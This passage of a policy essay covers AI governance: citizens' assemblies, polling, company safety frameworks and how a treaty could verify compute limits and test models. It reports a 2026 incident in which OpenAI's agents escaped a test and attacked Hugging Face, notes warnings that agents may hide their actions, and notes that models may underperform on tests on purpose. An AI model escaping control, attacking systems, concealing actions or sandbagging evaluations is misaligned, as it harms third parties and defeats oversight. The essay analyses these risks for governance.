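The Belgian panel met over three weekends, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). The Innovation in Politics Institute called it the EU's first citizens' assembly on AI, but the panel came too late to shape the EU's main AI law.

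KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes how one assembly worked. The organisers paid each member $500 and provided childcare. Members debated whether the county should drop an AI system when its error rate exceeds 15%, or set the limit nearer 5%. A recommendation needed 80% support to pass, and one against replacing whole departments with AI got 79%. If all 29 members voted, 23 were in favour and it failed by one vote.

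According to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*, the council was expected to say which proposals it would adopt and why. A duty to reply would be useful in any treaty that included an assembly, because officials would have to defend a refusal. Ireland went further. After an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, parliament put the question to a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters agreed.

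These assemblies dealt mostly with local or national policy, so they are only weak evidence of how citizens would handle a treaty on superintelligence. Language differences need not be an obstacle, though. About 150 people from across the EU finished a panel on democratic resilience in November 2026, according to AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026). The panel's recommendations went to the European Commission.

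In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang propose a global assembly independent of both developers and governments. Like Christoph, they see the AI race as a stag hunt, and they think the assembly would help rivals trust one another. However, its members could not tell whether a data centre was hiding a training run, so they would still depend on inspectors. Members from China might also be afraid to contradict their government.

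A global assembly chosen at random would also usually leave out the smallest countries. A sample of 1,000 people would include about 170 from China and 40 from the United States. Barbados would have a member in roughly one assembly out of thirty. Organisers could reserve places for small countries, but they would then have to settle the same arguments about seats as governments do.

Developers have run their own consultations. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reports that in 2023 Anthropic and a partner organisation asked roughly 1,000 Americans for principles to guide a model, and that the model trained on them was less biased in some areas. Yet a small team at Anthropic, with a few outside experts, wrote the principles the company published in January 2026. *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, by demnext, argues that the underlying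 problem is that the company sets the agenda and can ignore the answers.

Landemore would start with developers' chatbots, because they already reach about a billion people each. The chatbots would ask users what they want from AI and draft a global statement within months. People would then revise it in online discussions, followed by national assemblies and a global one. She admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. The conflict of interest seems worse than she acknowledges, because OpenAI's model, for example, would be summarising the public's views on what should be done about OpenAI.

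### Knowledge, capture and delay

One objection to involving citizens is that most people know little about AI. In the survey that preceded the Swiss assembly, 53% of respondents said they were not very or not at all familiar with it. Assembly members do learn, and the Snohomish debate about error rates was sensible, but learning gives their teachers influence. The Swiss members heard introductory talks by a professor from the centre that organised the event, and on average they ended with a more favourable view of AI. They rated the organisers as highly neutral, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), but a layperson can't easily notice what a lecture leaves out. Letting critics and developers each choose some of the speakers would help.

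Activists could also capture an assembly, because people who are invited at random still choose whether to attend. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of assemblies, argues that random selection protects against capture, but this holds only for the invitations. In Switzerland, only 177 of the 7,000 people contacted (2.5%) were willing to attend. Suppose 1% of the population are AI activists who would always volunteer, while everyone else volunteers at the Swiss rate. Activists would then be about 29% of the volunteers, and a random draw of 40 volunteers would include 11 or 12 of them on average.

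People already worried about AI could be overrepresented in a citizens' assembly. A forum post, *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, encouraged people worried about AI safety to volunteer as expert speakers and consider taking part as members, though it also asked them not to flood assemblies with applications. The Swiss organisers balanced their group by age, sex, education and politics. They should also have balanced it by attitude to AI, which they had already asked about in their questionnaire.

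Assemblies are also slow. No group of citizens could meet, learn and vote within the 24 hours that the ISIA draft gives its council to agree on an emergency order. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests a good division of labour, in which citizens decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, experts diagnose the incident, and citizens later review whether the officials kept within those limits. For example, an assembly could decide beforehand whether a director may shut down AI systems that hospitals rely on.

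Sceptics could add that hardly anyone is asking for citizens' assemblies. A British petition for an assembly on AI with binding recommendations closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. It needed 10,000 for a government response. However, people can want more say over AI without having heard of citizens' assemblies.

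### Seats, comments and complaints

Organisations can represent some citizens directly. Each member state of the International Labour Organization sends four delegates: two from its government, one from employers and one from workers. Each delegate votes independently. This has worked for a century partly because unions have members who can replace their leaders. Many groups that campaign about AI answer mainly to donors, so the drafters of a treaty should establish whom these groups represent before giving them votes.

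Public comment is open to everyone, which makes it easy to abuse. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules for internet providers, and it went on to repeal them. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, and that the broadband industry had paid for a campaign that produced millions of them. Language models make fake comments easier to produce and more convincing, so an agency should answer the arguments it receives and ignore how many people appear to have sent them.

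A right of complaint would let one person with a good case challenge the agency. Since 1993, people harmed by a World Bank project have been able to ask an independent panel to investigate whether the Bank broke its own rules. The first case concerned the Arun III dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from the project in 1995. The panel cannot award compensation or cancel a project itself. A similar panel for AI could investigate whether agency staff had approved a training run without the required tests or unfairly refused a researcher's request. Its members would need access to secret files, and complainants might have to accept a ruling with some of the reasons withheld.

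### What people tell pollsters

Surveys reach far more people than assemblies, but their results depend heavily on the question. The Swiss survey asked 734 people who should bear "primary responsibility" for governing AI. Some 31% chose the Swiss government, 7% international organisations and 6% technology companies, while 27% didn't know. When the same people rated how far they trusted various bodies to develop and use AI responsibly, 27% expressed high trust in international organisations such as the UN, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities and 10% for technology companies. The first question allowed only one answer, so the 7% for international organisations leaves out anyone who wanted their own government in charge with an international body to help it.

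How researchers count answers also matters. Respondents could pick two priorities for Swiss AI policy, and the report gives two figures for the same answers. Data protection was chosen by 68% of respondents and received 36.4% of responses.

American surveys find strong support for regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports a February poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI and wanted companies held accountable for harm. Respondents chose between opposing statements, which can inflate support for one statement if the other sounds reckless. The institute also campaigns for the principles the poll tested.

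Support for stopping superintelligence is lower but still substantial. In the institute's October 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% said superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Someone who expects such proof next year and someone who wants a permanent ban would both count towards the 64%. The Reuters/Ipsos respondents who said slowing AI development would be good committed to even less.

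The word "ban" in a poll question may change the result. In an American experiment published in 1941, 46% of respondents said the country should forbid speeches against democracy, but 62% of a similar group said it should not allow them. A pollster measuring support for an AI treaty could ask half the sample whether governments should "forbid" superintelligence and the other half whether they should "allow" it. The pollster could also test the effect of mentioning that some of the inspectors would be foreign. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, is right that polls give only broad indications of what people would accept.

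### Countries left out

In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent governance initiatives outside the UN, and only seven countries belonged to all of them. Since then, all 193 UN members have been able to join the Global Dialogue, and France brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the discussions at its G7 summit, according to Brookings. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence includes experts from Senegal, Brazil and Saint Kitts and Nevis, as its *Preliminary Report* (2026) shows. But these experts have a scientific mandate and don't speak for their governments.

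More countries now attend the discussions, but the commitments still come from small groups. Six governments signed the Paris declaration in November, and the White House Accord involved only one. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign, wants to connect local assemblies to the Global Dialogue. This would bring in more voices but give them no power, because the Dialogue has none.

Countries without frontier developers also need computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found cloud computing regions with GPUs, the chips used for AI, in only 30 countries. The United States and China together had 49 of these regions, and all other countries had 52. Most countries therefore rely on foreign services or on open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt.

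In November 2026, the UN panel said countries did not need frontier models to benefit from AI. They could use existing systems, adapt open models or build narrower ones, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel also wanted effective guardrails on frontier models before and during deployment. The next day, a summit in Barbados issued the Bridgetown Call to Action, which asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua reported that participants proposed regional pools of GPUs to give every country a basic level of computing power.

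These requests could conflict with strict safety rules. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. An agency might respond by restricting open models, which would most hurt the countries that depend on them. Those countries should have a vote on any such restriction. Shared GPUs would also let them test models themselves, so they could challenge a developer's safety claims without borrowing another government's experts.

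## Whether company promises hold without law

Citizens and small countries would have less need of a vote if developers reliably kept their own safety promises. Most of these promises are in documents called frontier safety frameworks, which companies write for themselves. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies began publishing them in September 2023. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

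In a framework, a company names the abilities it would consider dangerous and says what it will do if a model has them. The company itself then judges whether a model has those abilities and whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, exploit severe unknown flaws in real software or carry out complex attacks on highly secure targets, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026).

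*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes what a complete framework would contain. The company would first state how much risk it accepts, as a probability and a severity, for example a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that its model helps someone kill a thousand people. It would then choose a measurable sign of danger, such as a certain score on a virology test, and pair it with a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a limit on the share of harmful requests that get past its filters. If a model showed the sign of danger and its safeguards fell short of the standard, the company would pause.

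### The companies' best case

Developers know their models better than any official does, and can act on what they learn the same day, faster than any legislature could. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the critical level. It paused some internal work on Astra to tighten security and delayed the wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

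The pause is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI stopped only some of the work, and did so 17 days after admitting that its models had attacked another company. SB 53 had also required OpenAI to follow its published framework since January, so the company may have paused because of the law.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better example because the company lost money by keeping to its rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

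Companies also wrote the standards that legislators later adopted. California, New York and the EU all use safety frameworks in their rules, which companies had been publishing for nearly two years before the first of those rules applied, so legislators could see which promises companies considered practical.

### The Seoul commitments

The easiest voluntary promise to check dates from May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more signed later. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, leading developers without a safety framework were to publish one before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

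By March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. That November, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight companies that had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese signatories. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in summer 2026.

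A 60% success rate is poor for a promise that a company can keep by publishing a document. The American companies with the most capable models, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all published one. But signing was voluntary, and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

The signatories also made the much harder promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so one that does not want to stop can set them high or leave them vague.

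### What independent scorers found

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for combining every company's best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
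| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it accepts. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so an outsider could not tell whether a company that kept developing had broken its promise.

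A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. A regulator could therefore demand much more of most companies while asking only for things that at least one company had already promised. But the scores measure what companies wrote, so a careless company could score well by copying another's document, while a careful company with a short document would score badly.

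The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index also looks at conduct. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, with an A+ worth 4.3. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed. No company got more than a D+ for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. A less worried panel might have given higher grades, but anyone can check some of the facts behind them, such as whether a company has published a framework.

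The reviewers used evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the institute ranked OpenAI first for assessing risks. The next month, OpenAI's models escaped from a test. The index contained some warnings. OpenAI had disclosed that outside testing finished only after broad use inside the company. It also told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body of a serious incident, although SB 53 already required it to report some.

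The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the effectiveness of companies' safety frameworks uncertain, partly because there are no standard external audits. It also cites a study that found companies kept some earlier voluntary commitments much better than others.

### Promises that companies weakened

According to the Future of Life Institute, four of the five companies in its index with published frameworks have weakened or dropped a promise to pause.

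| Company | What changed | A remaining weakness | Grade for framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In February 2026, replaced a promise to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on competitors | Danger levels are mostly not numerical | B- |
| OpenAI | Since April 2025, may adjust its requirements in response to competitors | Executives can overrule the safety advisory group | C+ |
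| Google DeepMind | Effectively removed the pause commitments in earlier versions | Unclear who can halt a release | C |
| Meta | Weakened its pause commitments | Board has no stated power over releases | C- |

All four had also once banned military uses of their models, and all four reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

Companies can rewrite their policies whenever they like. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy between February and May 2026. Some revisions correct mistakes or respond to new evidence, and a policy that was never revised would soon be useless. But Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company publishes a list of changes with its reasons.

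A company can reasonably argue that its promise should depend on competitors, because if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But such promises are fragile. Suppose each of five companies independently has a 10% chance of dropping a safeguard for its own reasons. If their promises don't depend on one another, any one company has a 90% chance of keeping the safeguard. If each drops it as soon as another does, the safeguard survives only if all five would have kept it anyway, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

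Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms they could verify. The companies have not said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Companies cannot settle these questions by themselves, so the offer is worth little unless governments negotiate an agreement.

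### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). On 18 August, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which set out plans to secure its research environments, expand its monitoring of models' written reasoning and advance its alignment research. Eight days later it published a technical report, and two outside research firms published their own (Forlini, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

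This openness counts in OpenAI's favour, since SB 53 may not have required it to report the attack. But Hugging Face already knew about the attack and could have published what it knew.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face's staff tried to use another company's AI model against the attackers, but the model's restrictions on cybersecurity work hindered them. They switched to an open model from Z.ai, one of the companies with no published safety framework. A developer that sets its own restrictions may not have to think much about people who need the model for defence. A regulator could also get this wrong, but it could at least consult hospitals and software companies before setting a rule.

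*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) summarises the conclusions that the UN's scientific panel published on 21 September. The immediate lesson of the attack was that somebody had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were not keeping up with models' abilities. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but warned that stopping this attack did not mean people could reliably control AI agents.

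Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem and neglected the company's liability. Their complaint about this attack is fair if better security would have contained the agents. But the panel's greater concern would remain even if every company had excellent security, because more capable agents might learn to plan around it. Preventing security failures requires someone to make companies take known precautions, but guarding against more capable agents is harder for both companies and regulators because nobody knows which precautions would be enough.

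### Safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic

Self-governance also depends on the people inside a company who check its work. In August, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the team still existed and that its research leaders on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams are responsible for particular risks. Constantin worries that no single team sees all of these risks together.

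In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), OpenAI and the other signatories promised to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to safety. Only OpenAI has the information to tell whether its new arrangement keeps that promise, and it did not need anyone's permission to reorganise.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI said they had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the reason given was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job.

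Others left by choice, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, judged current models low-risk but personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

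A few departures are weak evidence about companies with thousands of employees, and a company may have good reason to fire someone who mishandles secrets. Still, a safety researcher who depends on the company for a salary is less free to object than an official or outside auditor the company cannot fire.

### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September, France convened a Security Council meeting at which Sam Altman and Dario Amodei asked governments for common standards. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Altman also wanted "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing information about them. Borenstein and Peltz report that Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing.

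Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, took this as an admission that self-governance was not enough. He told the Council that the companies were saying in stark terms that "it cannot be left to them" to prevent disaster.

A more suspicious reading is that the companies expect regulation and want to influence it. Their requests would require little change from them, since they already test their models and publish reports on misuse. In 2023, OpenAI's founders had wanted an international body that could restrict deployment. Both chief executives told the Council that they would slow down if they saw a threat, but both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for the industry to "pace the frontier". The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's reassuring public statements did not match its commercial conduct or its positions on legislation.

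Both readings are probably partly right, because a company can sincerely want rules and still prefer ones that are easy to follow. Altman and Amodei would be more convincing if they backed a specific law that let officials stop their companies' training runs. Miliband's conclusion does not depend on their motives, because even an honest developer has no authority over its competitors. Amodei himself said that managing the risks was "bigger than any one company".

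### What the new laws have achieved so far

Laws have already changed what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic now has a procedure for reporting incidents within legal deadlines. Meta says it will, as appropriate, give the authorities summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, which SB 53 requires of large developers.

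The laws have done less to stop companies from weakening their promises. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, when California's SB 53 was already in force. That law lets a developer weaken its framework if it explains why. Anthropic also has a separate document for complying with Californian and European law, so a promise that appears only in its own policy may not be enforceable under SB 53.

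The most forceful government actions have relied on other laws. In June, within days of the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended under an export-control directive that cited national security. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack cites general statutes. Governments can evidently act against a frontier developer when they want to, but export controls do not specify beforehand how safe a company's model has to be.

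The new laws are too recent for anyone to tell whether they make developers safer. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models four months ago, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. Much of the evidence is also not public. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised annual summaries of them until 2027.

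## Whether compliance could be verified, and how much could be published

Regulators usually know how much compute a developer has used only because the developer told them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that rules in the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. An international agency would have a harder job, because a government might help its developer cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes a state willing to spend billions of dollars on a secret project and perhaps billions more on hiding it.

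The agency's inspectors would have to establish three things:

1. Whether every large cluster of AI chips is on the agency's register.
2. Whether the chips on the register are doing what their owners say.
3. Whether any model has passed a capability threshold.

Inspectors could make a good start on the first within a year. The second needs equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet, and nobody has a reliable way to do the third.

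### Why inspectors would start with chips

Nearly all of the most advanced AI chips depend on ASML's machines, TSMC's factories and three makers of fast memory, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*. Ownership is also concentrated, with the United States holding about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%, according to figures cited by Gomes. Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. About 10,000 H100 chips draw 10 megawatts around the clock, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes.

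A hidden cluster matters more the faster someone could use it to break the rules. The table uses the same chip speed as the earlier calculation for 16 chips.

| H100 chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's limit) | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP (Forethought's limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
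| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 117 days |

Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts. A cluster just too small for satellites to find would need more than three years to exceed Forethought's limit, but little more than a day to exceed MIRI's. Verifying compliance with MIRI's limit therefore depends on tracking the chips.

As training came to need less compute, the higher limit would gradually lose its advantage. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, the lowest estimate that Barnett collected, a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ after four years to cover the same abilities, and 10,000 hidden chips could exceed that in two weeks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a given test score with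 less compute than earlier models needed. This would keep the limit up to date but would not make it easier to enforce.

Measuring training compute also misses some ways of making a model more capable. Ansari notes that fine-tuning a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, and that a model can do better with more compute for each answer. Start-ups have also trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier training, but if it can, inspectors will learn much less from counting the chips in one building.

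### What each method can detect

The preparation times below come mostly from Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What it detects | Does it exist? | Cost in secrecy | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Missing or moved chips | Only in part | Low: owners, locations, numbers | Under a year |
| Satellite and power data | Large undeclared sites | Yes | Low | Under a year |
| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are present | Yes | Moderate: building layouts and security | Under a year, or up to two for continuous monitoring |
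| Checks in or beside the chip | Where a chip is, how much it computes, perhaps what it computes | Some components | Low if the security holds | Two to three years for add-on devices, five to eight for new chips to spread |
| Re-running training records | False accounts of a training run | Early research | High: code, data and model weights | Probably several years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects, false records | Yes, in other fields | Depends on what staff reveal | Under a year |

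In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long the work would take once governments decided to pay for it. In April 2026, Ansari still found that the hardware checks most useful for a treaty were the least developed.

A register is easiest to keep for new chips, because inspectors could follow them from fewer than twenty factories. Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15%. They expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. Smuggling also makes chips harder to track. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network in 2025 that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in eight months. At MIRI's price for an H100, that is about 5,000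 chips, which could pass MIRI's limit by running for less than three days.

Satellites can look for data centres without the permission of the country below. In the test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts from its satellite image and missed all the smaller ones. Large sites have distinctive cooling towers, while smaller ones use the same equipment as hospitals and hotels. Intelligence agencies may do better, since this was a single test using public data. But nobody had tried to hide the test sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Electricity records are of limited help because paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power.

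On-site inspectors could compare serial numbers with the register, install cameras and watch the exits. These checks would show that the chips are there, but not what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart sensibly recommend keeping AI data centres away from military bases, so that inspections reveal fewer secrets unrelated to AI.

The least intrusive way to learn how chips are being used is to measure their power use and network traffic from outside. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated, but nobody has shown that such software works against an operator who is trying to fool it. If 100 of 10,000 computing jobs were forbidden training runs, and the software was right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it would flag 95 forbidden jobs and 495 permitted ones. Inspectors would need some other way to tell them apart.

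Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. An operator would divide a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. The groups could still run a chatbot but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. But the limits might also rule out uses such as video, and they would be less effective against training methods that need less communication.

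### Checks in the hardware

Servers around the world could check a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years. Keeping the chip's secret key secure matters more than the cost, because anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

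More ambitious designs would put a small secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if someone opens it. The processor could count operations or compare the chip's memory with the owner's records. Each government would have to be sure that the other had not built a secret means of control into the device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. This method provides raw evidence, which inspectors would still have to check against the rules.

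Ansari argues that hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find. The IAEA's seals and cameras work the same way. This is a realistic standard for a treaty between states, because even a well-equipped laboratory could not easily alter thousands of chips one by one. A backdoor added at the factory would be more dangerous, since it could affect every chip.

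Some designs would also let an authority switch chips off remotely. Countries that import their chips have good reason to object, because their hospitals' AI systems could be shut down during a trade dispute. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Leaving the switch out of devices meant for inspection would be safer still.

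### Checking the records

Repeating parts of a training run is the most direct way to check a developer's account of it. The developer saves copies of the model at regular points during training, along with the code and data it used between them. Inspectors choose some of these intervals at random, repeat the computation and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. If 5% of the intervals were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

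Inspectors would then add up the verified computing time to find how much was unaccounted for. Suppose they could verify 97% of the time at a site with 10,000 H100s. The remaining 3% could perform about 7.7 × 10²³ operations a month. That would exceed MIRI's limit in under six weeks, but one month's total would be less than a thousandth of Forethought's limit. A strict limit therefore requires almost perfect records as well as a better search for hidden chips.

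This method also exposes more confidential information than any other, because inspectors need the code and the model. In principle, they could do the work in a data centre that both sides trusted and that reported only whether the records matched. No such data centre exists, and Scher and Thiergart call building one "a tall order". Until one is built, governments could fall back on MIRI's rule that owners switch off chips whose use inspectors can't check, though any useful work those chips were doing would stop.

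### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can report things that no sensor would detect, such as an order to falsify a safety test. Inspectors could start interviewing staff within months, preferably in a neutral country and with guarantees of the staff's safety. Besides asylum, which MIRI's agreement includes, whistleblowers would need a reporting channel that their own government could not monitor. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows why the treaty should specify exactly what staff may tell an inspector. Otherwise, a company could treat a legitimate report as a leak.

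Baker and colleagues combine whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence with three kinds of hardware check, each meant to provide separate evidence. They found plausible answers to every problem they identified, but expect that states could get around the hardware checks until much more research is done. For now, an agency would rely mainly on people, and how well this works depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are.

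If each of the three methods that rely on people had a 40% chance of exposing a secret project, and the methods were independent, together they would have a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³). That leaves a 22% chance of missing the project. In the earlier example, this would satisfy the worried government, which could accept a 46% chance that a rival cheated and won, but not the confident one, which could accept only about 12%. The true chance of missing the project is probably higher, because a team loyal enough to produce no whistleblower might also get through interviews.

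Inspectors would also have to work faster as time went on. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause during which countries keep adding compute. The more compute they have, the sooner a secret project can match the most advanced AI from before the pause, and the less time other governments have to respond. This is a good reason to limit chip production during a long pause, even if every existing chip is on the register.

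### Testing the model

To check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, inspectors need to know that they have the right model, that neither side's secrets will leak, and that the test works.

Inspectors can check that the model in use is the one that was tested by comparing digital fingerprints of the two models' weights. Some Nvidia chips can already run approved code in a sealed environment that hides the model from the tester and the test from the developer, but when Scher and Thiergart wrote, this worked on only one chip at a time. They estimated that a usable system for matching models would take one to four years. Until then, inspectors could watch the developer run the tests, but this would expose more of the developer's secrets.

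Even with better security, tests could miss dangerous abilities. Testers may not know how to bring out a model's full ability, and a developer could train the model to underperform. A sufficiently advanced model might also underperform on its own, and Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to rule this out. A test that finds a dangerous ability is therefore much better evidence than one that finds nothing. The duty to convene states in the Norway-Finland Call could work well when a test finds a dangerous ability, but a licence that depends on finding none needs a wide safety margin.

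### What the IAEA publishes

The agency cannot publish the weights of a model it has inspected, because that would spread the technology it was set up to control. Keeping a developer's algorithms secret also protects the developer. But neither reason justifies hiding how the agency's members voted or whether it found a violation, since secrecy about those decisions mostly protects the agency itself.

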